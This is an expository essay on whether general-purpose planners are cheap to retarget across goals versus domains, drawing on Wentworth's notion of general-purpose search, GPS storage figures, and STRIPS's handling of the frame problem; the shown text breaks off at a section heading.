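# Whether a general planner is cheap to retarget when its world model must be rewritten for each task

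## The claim that an optimizer is a search engine with a replaceable goal

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs for deciding in advance what to do. A planner takes a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Researchers have built such programs since 1957, beginning with the General Problem Solver, which, as its name suggests, was meant to solve every kind of problem with one method.

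Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend, want to know what makes a system an optimizer, meaning something that steers the world towards a particular outcome. One of their answers is that an optimizer contains a general search process with a replaceable goal. Planners are the clearest example, because their goals are written explicitly and anyone can change them. But a planner also needs a description of how the world works, and for most of the history of planning research a person has had to write it.

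### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, starts with the job of a man who helped run the web forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, the man built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. He did most of these things only once, and did them decently. People seem able to take on fairly arbitrary goals and work out how to meet them. Wentworth calls the part of this ability that finds plans "general-purpose search". It is a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

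The definition concerns what goes in and what comes out. It leaves the inner workings open, and it does not require the process to solve every problem. Its key property is retargetability: because the goal is an input, whoever runs the process can aim it elsewhere by passing in another goal. Wentworth gives the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes through a graph, that is, a set of points with links between them, such as towns and roads. A* grows routes outward from the start. At each step it extends the route through whichever point *n* has the smallest value of

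f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to *n* and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. On a road map the straight-line distance to the destination will do for h. Nothing in the procedure refers to Los Angeles or Seattle, so any two points on the map can be the start and the end. The same code can also find a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento as one leg of the longer trip. A search that calls itself on smaller problems in this way has a constant use for a replaceable goal, which is one of Wentworth's reasons for expecting to find such searches inside trained neural networks.

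All of this happens on one map. Wentworth uses "search" to mean only finding promising plans, and he explicitly excludes gathering information, building and updating models, and carrying out plans. A general problem-solver also needs to do these things, but they are separate from search.

He also argues that heuristics, the estimates or rules that determine which options a search tries first (such as h in the formula), tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with almost any road trip, wherever it begins and ends, but not with moderating a debate. He does not think a new environment makes search unworkable, because there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as solving an easier version of the problem first. Still, on his account, a new environment makes very different demands on a search than a new goal in a familiar environment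 does.

His plan for aligning AI relies on the goal being replaceable. In an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposed finding an AI system's internal search process and its concept of whatever its makers want, then pointing the search at that concept. Commenters doubted that heuristics would still work after the goal changed.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a "microscopic perturbation" is enough to give it a different target. A robot with the goal of moving a vase is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers will make it take the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, since no tiny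 change will bring it to rest at another spot. Trees are somewhere in between, because changing the shape of their leaves would require editing the genes in every cell.

The robot passes easily because it already knows what it needs to about vases, floors and its own arm, and the microscopic change doesn't alter that knowledge. Flint's example does not cover a robot that has to pour soup instead. There is also no agreed definition of optimization to appeal to, according to Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page from a group that works on the theory of agents. The page lists retargetability as one measure of an optimizer's strength.

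### The four parts of a planning task

Planning researchers keep the goal and the knowledge of the world apart as a matter of routine. The formal definition that Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, gives is typical. Without one refinement (rules that derive some facts from others), a planning task has four parts:

- **State variables**, each with a finite list of possible values. A state gives every variable a value.
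- **Actions.** Each has preconditions, which are values that certain variables must have before the action can happen, and effects, which are the new values it produces. A variable that the effects do not mention keeps its old value.
- **An initial state.**
- **A goal**, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others free.

A plan is a sequence of actions that begins in the initial state, satisfies each action's preconditions at the time it is taken, and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. The search engine is the part of the planner that looks for a plan. The state variables and actions make up the domain model, which is a symbolic world model for one kind of task. More broadly, a world model is anything a planner uses to predict the effects of its actions, including models that a neural network has learned.

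Helmert illustrates the definition with a postal service that has two cities, three cars, a truck and two parcels. A smaller service is enough here, with one van, one parcel and three places (a depot, a shop and a house). One road joins the depot to the shop and another joins the shop to the house. The domain model needs two variables: the position of the van, with three values, and the position of the parcel, with four (the three places and "in the van"). That makes twelve states. The model also needs ten actions, made up of four drives (each road in each direction), three loadings and three unloadings. The preconditions for loading at the shop are that the van and the parcel are both there, and the effect is that the parcel is in the van. Driving from the depot to the shop requires the van to be at the depot and puts it at the shop.

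Suppose the van starts at the depot, the parcel starts at the shop, and the goal is to have the parcel at the house. The table gives the shortest plan for this task and for three variations, each of which changes one thing.

| Variation | What someone has to edit | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Drive to shop, load, drive to house, unload |
| New goal: parcel at the depot | One value | Drive to shop, load, drive to depot, unload |
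| New initial state: van at the house, parcel at the depot | Two values | Drive to shop, drive to depot, load, drive to shop, drive to house, unload |
| New actions: each drive burns one unit of fuel, the tank holds two, and the van can refuel at the depot; it starts with one unit | A new variable and its starting value; eight drives in place of four; two refuelling actions | Refuel, drive to shop, load, drive to house, unload |

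The number of drives doubles in the last row because each drive now needs two versions, one that takes the tank from two units to one and another that takes it from one to zero. The search engine is the same program in every row.

### Goal change and domain change

A goal change gives the planner a new goal but keeps the same world model. The second row is a goal change. The third row changes the initial state, which also leaves the model unchanged. A domain change gives the planner a task that its current world model cannot express, such as one involving fuel.

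A domain change may become apparent when the goal is stated, or only when a plan fails. If someone asks for the van to finish with a full tank, the old model has no variable for fuel, so the goal cannot be written. But if the goal is still to get the parcel to the house, the old model can still express it. The engine returns the old four-step plan, and the van runs out of fuel at the shop with the parcel on board. No improvement to the search would have prevented this, because the engine can check a plan only against the model it has.

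The line between the two kinds of change depends partly on the modeller. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) explains an early decision in the language's design to describe the actions separately from the particular objects, initial conditions and goals, so that one domain description can serve many problems. The actions are templates: *drive* applies to any vehicle and any two places with a road between them. Adding a school on a new road therefore takes only a few lines in the problem file. In the flat list of ten actions above, the same change would require a new value for each variable and four new actions. A good domain model requires its author to guess in advance which things will vary and write templates that cover them.

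A good guess saves a lot of work. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes how planners are used to test video games. An expert writes one domain model of the game's mechanics, which can serve for hundreds of tests, and revises it only after a major change to the game. Software extracts the initial state from the game. Only the goal is new each time, and the authors wanted language models to translate it from the testers' informal English.

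They tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals across eight domains, and half of the goals were deliberately inexpressible. The prompt listed the possible reasons: classical planning cannot represent the goal, the domain lacks a matching predicate or function, the necessary objects are missing, or the wording is too ambiguous. The models handled between 92 and 96 per cent of the goals correctly. Their most common mistake, made 18 times across the six models, was to produce a PDDL goal when the domain could not express what the tester wanted. They refused expressible goals nine times. So even translating goals, which is the easier part, includes noticing when a request requires a change to the domain.

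### What "cheap" can mean

The most visible part of adapting a planner to a new task is the text that must be rewritten, and a crude ratio, the rewriting share, allows comparison between systems. It is the amount of text that a person or program must newly write for the task, divided by the size of the whole system that then runs. An imaginary planner might have a search engine of 50,000 lines, a domain model of 200 and a problem file of 50, one line of which states the goal. Changing the goal has a rewriting share of one line in 50,250, or about 0.002 per cent. Changing the domain, which replaces both files, has a share of about 0.5 per cent. The second figure is misleading because the ratio measures text rather than effort. It would roughly halve if the engine were twice as long, though the modeller's work would be the same.

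The effort of writing a world model is largely expert labour. Shah, Chrpa and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning*, wrote domain models for three real applications (calibrating machine tools, managing road accidents and controlling urban traffic) and compared ways of doing it. Traditionally, a PDDL expert writes the model in a text editor. This produces a first version quickly, but that version needs a lot of testing before it is acceptable, and the only way to find the bugs is to run a planner on toy problems and check the plans for anything that makes no sense. Forgotten constraints are a frequent cause. In the calibration model, the action of setting up an instrument on one axis of the machine has eleven conditions, including that it is a working day. Shah and colleagues also found that hand-written models often slowed the planners down, so even a correct model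 can make planning slower if it is poorly written.

Two old problems in AI help explain why such lists are hard to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines the frame problem as the challenge of representing the effects of actions in logic without spelling out many obvious non-effects. The qualification problem is how to state when an action works without listing everything that could prevent it.

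Computation must be counted separately, because even a one-line goal that takes a second to type may take far longer to plan for. If the delivery service had ten parcels instead of one, it would have 3 × 4¹⁰ states, a little over three million, and real tasks are far bigger. Helmert notes that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Learned world models also need data, from recordings or trial runs. The rewriting share is least informative for these models, because a network can be retrained from scratch for weeks without anyone writing a new line of code.

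Finally, it matters whether the designer or the system rewrites the domain model. *PDDL-ART* (2026) presents a robot-planning framework that writes its own domain and problem files from one demonstration of a task and a description in words, without a template from an expert. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, help to check and correct the files. The domain model still has to change, but computation and a demonstration replace much of the expert's labour. However, the resulting model contains only the predicates and actions inferred from that demonstration, and a mistaken visual judgement can introduce errors into parts that were right before.

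Planning researchers would find it odd to describe a planner without its model. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, treats planners as one kind of solver, a program that accepts any instance of some type of model and computes its solution, and says that they require both models and general algorithms that scale. A system can avoid depending on a model by not planning. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) contrasts a solver, which can plan ahead but must have knowledge of its environment, with a controller, which acts without that knowledge but has to explore. Users of planners can even keep the model and replace the search engine. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) points out that any planner that complies with the PDDL standard can process the same files, so a user can exchange a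 fast planner for one that guarantees the shortest plan.

This leaves two readings of the claim about optimizers. If the world model is just another input, then a planner that routes vans today and calibrates machine tools tomorrow is retargetable in a wide sense, and such engines have existed for decades. If the world model is part of the machine, the same planner is retargetable only within one domain, and someone has to rebuild part of it for each new one. The definition is consistent with both readings. Better evidence comes from cases where people moved planners from one kind of task to another, which can show whether changing the goal was enough or whether each move required a new model, and if so, who wrote it and how long it took.

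## The General Problem Solver and its task environments

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in logic, and they used it to explore general methods of solving problems and to simulate how people solve them. Much as the claim about optimizers would suggest, they divided it into a fixed core that did the problem-solving and a separate part, called a task environment, that held everything specific to one class of problems. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) records how much of the computer's memory each part filled, so we can work out how much of the program was new for each kind of task.

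### Means-ends analysis

GPS solves problems by means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the desired one, picks a difference between them, and tries an action that tends to remove differences of that kind. In the vocabulary of GPS, a situation is an object and an action is an operator. In a logic problem, for example, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them. A table of connections lists the operators worth trying for each kind of difference.

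All the work takes the form of three types of goal, which can create one another:

- **Transform object A into object B.** GPS compares the two. If they match, it has finished. Otherwise it sets a goal of reducing the difference it has found, and then a goal of transforming the resulting object into B.
- **Reduce a difference between A and B.** GPS looks up the difference in the table of connections. It takes the first operator that it has not yet tried and that passes a quick test of feasibility, and sets a goal of applying that operator to A.
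- **Apply an operator to A.** If A meets the operator's conditions, GPS produces the new object. If it doesn't, the mismatch is another difference, and GPS sets a goal of reducing it.

Newell follows the program through a small problem, turning R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R. Here · means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then". GPS first compares the formulas as wholes. Both are joined by "and" and contain the same letters, but R is on the left in the first and on the right in the second, which is a difference in position. The first operator in the table for this difference swaps the two sides of an "or". It fails the feasibility test because the formula is an "and". The next operator swaps the two sides of an "and", giving (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.

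GPS then compares the formula with the target again and finds an "if" in the bracket where the target has an "or". The table supplies a rule that turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B". Once the two negations cancel, the formula is (P ∨ Q) · R. P and Q are still in the wrong order, which GPS can now fix with the rule for swapping the sides of an "or". The solution takes three operators and ten goals.

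Before trying to reduce a new difference, GPS also checks its rank on a list of differences ordered by difficulty. A wrong connective inside a bracket ranks as easier than a wrong position in the whole formula, so the second step counts as progress. If the new difference had been harder than the old one, GPS could have rejected the goal.

All three operators in this problem worked at the first attempt. When an operator's conditions are not met, GPS has to work backwards. In the delivery example described earlier, suppose the van is at the depot and a parcel at the shop must go to the house. Unloading at the house would remove the difference in the parcel's position, but the parcel must first be in the van. GPS therefore sets a subgoal of getting it there, for which the relevant operator is loading at the shop. Loading requires the van to be at the shop, so GPS selects driving, which is possible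 straight away. After the drive and the loading, the van still has to get to the house, so GPS adds a second drive before unloading the parcel.

This procedure is the same for logic problems and for vans, but the table of connections and the ranking of differences are specific to the task environment, and whoever set up that environment had to write them by hand. Later planners compute much of this guidance from the domain model. These heuristics support Wentworth's view that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. One table served every logic problem, whatever the target formula, but it would have been useless for a problem involving a boat.

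### What a task environment contained

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS must have before it can start work:

1. a description of the solution, or a test for recognizing one
2. a set of terms for describing states
3. a set of operators, with the conditions for applying them
4. a set of differences, with tests that detect them
5. a table that connects each difference with the operators relevant to it.

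The first item is the goal, and the second and third make up the domain model. The last two specify how GPS should search, and a modern planner would not need the user to supply them. The storage figures for a task environment therefore include search instructions as well as the domain model.

Each environment also had its own routines for reading and printing problems. A logic formula, for example, was entered as a line of symbols, but the program needed it as a tree, with the main connective at the top and the parts below. One routine converted the line into a tree, and another converted the tree back into a line for printing.

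Newell explains that the design of GPS assumes problems fall into large classes, and that the problems in each class share the same facts, heuristics and operations. Once someone supplies what it takes to "know about" chess or symbolic logic, GPS can attempt many problems in that subject. The core refers only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract. To switch environments, a routine fills a set of memory cells with the names of the new environment's routines and lists. It blanks out the cells that the new environment doesn't use, so that nothing from the old one can run by accident.

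### The storage figures

GPS-2-2 ran on computers with about 32,000 words of fast memory, where a word is the basic unit of storage. Half of this was working space for the goals and formulas the program created as it ran. The programming language, IPL-V, took up 7,000 words, and the Experimenter, which set up problems and reported what happened, took up another 1,100. The core of GPS took up about 4,700 words, more than the entire memory of the computer that had run the first version.

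GPS-2-2 had two finished task environments, one for a set of exercises in symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In this puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

| What is new | Words | Routines among them | Share of core plus environment |
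|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic logic environment | 2,100 | 900 | 31% |
| Missionaries and cannibals environment | 900 | 600 | 16% |
| One more logic problem | about 60 | none | 0.9% |

The last row uses Newell's figure of about 30 words for a logic formula and counts two formulas per problem, one to start from and one to aim at. If only the target changes, the share is about 0.4 per cent. GPS also keeps a record of 100 to 150 words for each goal, but it builds that record itself. The person setting the problem supplies only the formulas and a short list that names them and gives the type of goal.

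So a new kind of task required roughly 15 to 35 times as much new material as another problem in logic. Newell warns that the program was constantly changing and that the figures include alternative versions of some routines. The logic environment also includes formulas for particular problems, which ought to count as part of those problems, not as part of the environment. The percentages also depend on what the total includes. With IPL-V and the Experimenter counted, the two environments make up about 14 and 6.5 per cent of the system.

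A more informative figure is the number of words in each environment that were program code rather than lists and descriptions. Two-thirds of the missionaries environment was code. In logic, an operator could usually be written as a pattern, such as A · B ⇒ B · A, and the core already had a general procedure for matching a pattern to a formula and filling in the result. A boat trip did not fit this notation, so the missionaries environment included a routine that carried out the crossings when the core called it.

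Another routine checked whether the missionaries on one bank were safe by pairing them off with the cannibals there. The bank could be specified as the left, the right, the one the boat was leaving or the one it was approaching. GPS needed these options to simulate people, including their mistakes. The human subjects tended to check, for example, the left bank and the bank of arrival. When these were the same bank, they could miss a breach of the rules on the other one.

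The puzzle also led to a change outside its task environment. The human subjects moved physical pieces across a drawing of the river, and often forgot every position between the start and the one before the latest move. To imitate them, GPS's programmers wrote an alternative top-level routine that worked only from the current position and undid a move that broke the rules by making another move. Newell calls the routine reasonably general but adds that no one had tried it on any other task. In the memory plan, the routine is part of the core, so the 900 words do not include all the work done for this puzzle.

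### A plan for adding trigonometry

Newell's guide shows how someone would write a new environment, whereas the finished ones show only how much had to be written. It plans a third environment, in which GPS would prove trigonometric identities. People had already simulated GPS on this task by hand in some detail, but nobody had run it on the machine. Newell says that adding an environment "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works", and that the best approach is to take the list of entries for an existing environment and decide what each should become.

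The logic environment has 18 entries. The plan leaves out seven of them, at least to begin with, because they only tidy up the printed output or deal with features that trigonometry may not need. The remaining eleven are as follows:

| Origin | Entries |
|---|---|
| New for trigonometry (5) | Ranking of differences; reading expressions; printing expressions; list of operators; table of connections |
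| Borrowed from logic (5) | List of variables; similarity test; comparison of objects; comparison of operators; feasibility test |
| General routine in the core (1) | Test of whether two expressions are identical |

Half of the entries in the task environment can be reused, but the new ones include much of the work. The routine for reading expressions would have to recognize addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and equality. A minus sign might join two terms or belong to only one. Multiplication was written with one asterisk and powers with two, so the routine had to check the characters next to an asterisk to interpret it. Since equality now appeared inside the expressions, the rules needed another symbol to separate their two sides.

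Most of the operators were easy to write. The identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 would go in as two rules, one for each direction, because GPS did not support two-way rules. The difficult operator was "combine", which simplifies an expression by repeatedly applying small laws such as x/x = 1, x⁰ = 1 and x + x = 2x. No single pattern can express this. Newell proposed writing it as a program, as someone had already done for the first version of GPS in about 200 instructions. The alternative was to give GPS each law as a separate rule and hope that it would simplify expressions in the course of its general attempts to solve the problem. Newell thought GPS might then also need new kinds of difference to push it towards simpler expressions.

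Other difficulties concerned representation. Rules such as A(B + C) = AB + AC assume a sum of exactly two terms, so GPS could not apply them directly to a sum with any number of terms. The plan avoids this problem by using only fixed numbers of terms. GPS also needed a way to do arithmetic that would reduce 4/2 to 2 but leave 3/2 unchanged. Rewriting x − y as x + (−y) might allow several operators for handling negation in logic to carry over to trigonometry, but if subtraction remained an operation on two terms, "combine" would have to perform their functions.

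The borrowed parts were also provisional. The similarity test from logic would group sums with sums and products with products, which Newell considered a good start but probably not quite right for trigonometry. The plan also allowed for conceptual errors that would appear only when the program ran. Trigonometry was an easy case, chosen because it is so much like logic. Newell expected a much harder problem with chess or an unfamiliar puzzle, which was how to represent the task so that GPS could work on it at all.

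All this counts against treating the world model as just another input. Although Newell knew the program as well as anyone, the plan still involved writing new code, provisionally reusing old routines and revising the result after the first runs. By contrast, someone who wanted a proof of another logic formula didn't need to understand GPS's internal conventions.

### Eleven tasks

Giving the core a richer language for describing tasks can make a new environment less work to add, because the user can write a description where GPS-2-2 needed a program. Ernst and Newell (1967) took this approach in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Earlier versions of GPS had solved three kinds of problem. The generalized version attempted eleven tasks, including the missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, the parsing of sentences and the completion of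 letter series. It solved all but the bridges of Königsberg, in which the task is to find a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists.

The missionaries puzzle shows what the richer descriptions changed. In GPS-2-2, a special routine performed the crossings, and the core had no access to the reasons a crossing was or was not possible. In the generalized version, the user could describe a crossing as data by stating which quantities moved from one bank to the other and which conditions had to hold. A general procedure in the core interpreted this description. The user still had to work out what a crossing was, but no longer had to program it.

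Hand-written routines did have advantages. In GPS-2-2, the comparison routine was part of the task environment, so its author could make it look for anything that might help with a proof. In Newell's example, the difference in position depends on where the letters fall across the whole formula, and the routine that found it was written for such formulas.

Part of GPS's apparent general ability in logic therefore came from code that its developers had written for logic. The rewriting share counts this code only as work needed to retarget GPS and does not measure the proofs it makes possible.

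Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tension between power and generality across the field, while warning that he is a partisan in some of these disputes. The early programs each showed that a machine could do one difficult task, such as playing chess or proving theorems. From the mid-1960s, many researchers turned to the range of simple things that any person can do. They studied small puzzles that would once have seemed trivial, such as how a monkey can get at a bunch of bananas, which was also one of GPS's eleven tasks. By 1975 the emphasis had moved again, to expert systems, which used large amounts of knowledge about one domain to deal with realistic problems. Newell says that search kept appearing in these systems, except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge that people had put in.

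According to this history, the field recovered the power it had given up largely by writing more about each domain. Searching through more possibilities was another way to gain power, but it did not lead to generality either. The best chess programs of the mid-1970s examined about a million positions for each move, but they played only chess.

### The father and his sons

Two tasks can look alike to a person and still need different descriptions. The eleven tasks included a second river-crossing puzzle. A father who weighs 200 pounds has two sons who weigh 100 pounds each, and their boat can carry only 200 pounds. The solution takes five crossings: both sons go over, one comes back, the father goes over, the other son comes back, and both sons go over again.

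Anyone who has solved the missionaries puzzle will see the resemblance. There is a river, a boat with a limit on what it can hold, a group on one bank that wants to be on the other, and the nuisance that somebody always has to bring the boat back. But the missionaries environment in GPS-2-2 would not have covered this puzzle. Its safety check paired missionaries with cannibals, and here there are neither. The new puzzle also needs weights, because the boat can take both sons but not the father and a son, whereas a limit of two people was enough for the missionaries. (The missionaries puzzle later became a standard test of how easily a formal language can absorb variations of this sort.)

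The search engine may not be to blame. Someone with both puzzles in mind could have written one model of river crossings, with a weight for each passenger, a limit for the boat and an optional rule about who may be left with whom. Switching puzzles would then have meant changing a few values. But as with PDDL's action templates, the modeller would have had to guess in advance what would vary. GPS could not detect that the tasks were similar, so it could not adapt one description to fit the other.

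Whether one task environment could be reused in another depended on the form of its descriptions, and a person's sense of which tasks are alike is an unreliable guide to that. Trigonometry and logic are different subjects, but five of the eleven entries in the plan for trigonometry came from logic, because both subjects consist of rewriting expressions with brackets. The river puzzles have much the same story, but they differ in what the boat's limit measures and in which crossings the rules allow.

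### The reply: later problems are still problems

Critics of this kind of AI argued that the real problem-solving happens before the program starts, while somebody is putting the problem into a suitable form. Newell and Simon answered, in an argument Simon repeats, that if this were right, only the first in a series of tasks from the same environment could be a problem, because the later ones would already be formulated. Yet the later tasks plainly can be problems, since someone who has learnt the rules of a logical system still has to find each proof.

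This reply answers the strong form of the objection. GPS received the rules of logic once and then had to find a different sequence of rules for each pair of formulas. The storage figures also support the reply. Each logic problem takes about 60 words of memory, so 35 problems would fill as much memory as the logic environment. Over a long enough series of problems, the environment therefore adds little memory per problem. Within the domain, GPS was retargetable in exactly the sense Wentworth describes.

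But the reply works only for tasks "from the same environment", so its force depends on how many such tasks there are. Logic has an endless supply of problems, but the missionaries environment contained only one, so all 900 words went towards a single solution. A person could have given GPS a different starting position, or asked it to get only the missionaries across, but there was little demand for that. A planner that is given a new kind of task every day will usually be working on the first problem in an environment.

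Simon also concedes to the critics that much of the effort of solving problems goes into structuring them, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He comes close to saying that the world contains no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized. Even chess is ill-structured over a whole game, since the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the outset, the architect has no definite test of whether a design is acceptable and no way to list the possible designs, which might include a geodesic dome or an A-frame, in materials from reinforced concrete to camel hides or ice. GPS would need its terms and operators before it started, whereas an architect keeps finding new ones in memory and reference books until late in the work. Simon still saw no reason to think that such problems required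 a new kind of program. If the architect's ideas all come from memory or a library, a machine with access to a large enough store of information might also extend its description of the problem as it worked. The program would then do the rewriting instead of the programmer, but GPS itself did not do this.

Simon writes that a problem that involves acting on the external world is well structured only if its representation reflects the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy. GPS never faced this demand because it worked only on formal problems, where a river crossing succeeds if the rules allow it. Architects use drawings and scale models to help predict how a building will behave, but the building may still behave differently. Simon gives the example of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked, though presumably he did not design them to.

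## STRIPS and the robot Shakey: stating what an action leaves unchanged

When GPS moved two missionaries across the river, the people left on the bank stayed there without a rule to keep them in place. The routine for a crossing changed a few values in the computer's memory, and the rest stayed as they were. In logic, a fact that holds before an action can't be assumed to hold afterward unless that can be proved. This became a problem at the end of the 1960s, when researchers tried to make programs plan by proving theorems about the world. Having to specify everything that each action leaves unchanged, known as the frame problem, could make every domain model enormous. The usual solution was to build into the planner the assumption that an action changes only what its description lists, so that the domain models didn't have to include it.

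### Planning as proof

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligence into two parts that roughly match a world model and a search engine. The "epistemological" part represents the world in such a form that solutions follow from the facts, and the "heuristic" part finds the solutions. They thought that most research so far had gone into the heuristic part, so they worked on the other. Their notation, the situation calculus, labels every changeable fact with the situation in which it holds. If Box2 is at place c to begin with, we write

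at(Box2, c, S₀).

An action turns one situation into another. Going from a to c in S₀ produces the situation result(goto(a, c), S₀), or S₁ for short. To find a plan, a program tries to prove that some situation reachable from S₀ satisfies the goal. The actions in the proof are the plan. Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, wrote QA3, a program that planned this way with a general theorem prover.

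Suppose a robot at a has to gather three boxes, which are at b, c and d. It can leave Box1 at b and bring the others there by going to c, pushing Box2 to b, going to d and pushing Box3 to b. Whoever wrote the domain model specified the effects of both actions. After goto(m, n), the robot is at n. The action push(k, m, n) requires the robot and the object k to be at m, and afterwards both are at n.

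The proof fails at the second step. The robot can push Box2 from c only if both are at c in S₁. Going to c puts the robot there, but the only fact about Box2 gives its position in S₀, and no axiom implies that the box is still there in S₁. The prover needs a further axiom, that an object stays where it is when the robot goes somewhere. An axiom that states what an action leaves unchanged is called a frame axiom. Pushing needs one too, because it leaves every box but one where it was.

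The proof works with these two axioms, but most of it shows what stays the same. It uses the effects of actions five times, for three new positions of the robot and two of boxes. It uses the frame axioms ten times, to keep Box1 in place through all four actions, Box3 through the three before its push, and Box2 through one action before its push and two after it. Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993), in *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence*, distinguish the work of writing the frame axioms from the work the program does in computing with them after every action. Here there is little to write, but computing with the frame axioms is already most of the work.

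McCarthy and Hayes met the problem in a proof about a telephone call, in which a caller looks up a friend's number and dials it. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and that the friend was at home, but they could not prove that either was still true after the caller looked up the number. They repaired the proof by expanding the axiom about looking up numbers to include that this action changes neither fact, and called the addition "quite ad hoc".

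### Counting frame axioms

The boxes needed only two frame axioms because there were two actions and one kind of fact about boxes. In general, each action needs a frame axiom for every property it does not change. Most actions change very little, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N frame axioms. For example, a domain with 10 actions and 50 properties has 500 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes three properties, 30 pairs are effects and the other 470 each need a frame axiom.

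The list also grows whenever anyone extends the model. An eleventh action that changes three of the existing properties needs 47 frame axioms, which brings the total to 517. Suppose someone then adds a fifty-first property, colour, which only one of the actions changes. Each of the other ten needs an axiom stating that it does not change anything's colour, and the total rises to 527. To write those ten axioms, the modeller has to go back to actions that have nothing to do with colour and that already worked.

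The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that a single rule to replace them all, such as that anything blue stays blue, would be false, and that we will want to leave room for actions such as painting something red. People really believe that blue things stay blue unless something changes their colour, and "unless" is awkward to express in classical logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove any. If the axioms already prove that a box keeps its colour when the robot moves it, a later axiom about moving the box into a pot of paint cannot cancel that proof and can only add a second conclusion that contradicts the first.

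### The STRIPS rule

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, avoided the problem by taking change out of the logic altogether. Their planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, describes the world at one moment as a set of logical formulas with no situation labels. Each action has a precondition and two lists. For pushing object k from m to n they are:

- **Precondition:** the robot is at m, and k is at m.
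- **Delete list:** the robot is at m; k is at m.
- **Add list:** the robot is at n; k is at n.

To apply an action, STRIPS removes the formulas on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and, by what is called the STRIPS rule, keeps all the others. The rule lets facts persist without further work, as computer memory had done for GPS. The theorem prover only checks whether a goal or a precondition follows from one set of formulas, so it never has to reason about change. McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested a similar approach, in which one states what each action changes and presumes that the rest stays the same, as it does when a program assigns a new value to one variable.

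Under this rule, the domain with 10 actions and 50 properties needs 30 effects and no frame axioms. The lists may contain more than 30 entries, since a change of position requires both a deletion and an addition. STRIPS easily found the four-step plan for the three boxes. According to Fikes and Nilsson, Green's program had not solved this version of the problem, although it had solved a simpler one that needed only two actions.

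The rule requires care with derived facts. Suppose STRIPS infers from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores this as a new formula. When the robot pushes one box away, the delete list removes the box's old position but not the stored inference, which is now false. Fikes and Nilsson therefore chose a few basic kinds of fact, such as position, and attached to every derived fact a record of the basic facts behind it, so that deleting a basic fact would also delete everything derived from it. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993), they called their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and noted that a satisfactory formal account took many more years.

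STRIPS also eliminated the hand-written table of connections that GPS had needed. It tries to prove the goal from the current formulas, and if it fails, it treats the unfinished proof as the difference. It then searches the add lists for a formula that would allow the proof to continue, and considers any action that adds one. The add lists thus both describe the world and guide the search. This guidance is fallible because this step ignores the delete lists, and an action may delete another fact the proof relied on.

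Both changes make it less work to move a planner to a new domain. Fikes and Nilsson programmed persistence once, so nobody who wrote a domain model afterward had to state it. When the delivery service had to account for fuel, the three loading and three unloading actions needed no editing, whereas with frame axioms each would have needed a statement that it left the tank unchanged. The same rule appears in PDDL, which descends from STRIPS, and in Helmert's definition of a planning task, where a variable keeps its value unless an effect mentions it.

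The saving makes the search engine less general, because the engine now has a built-in assumption that things stay as they are unless the planner acts on them. This assumption works well for boxes in an office but badly for the weather. In a domain where much changes on its own, the modeller would have to work around the engine.

### Reiter's version in logic

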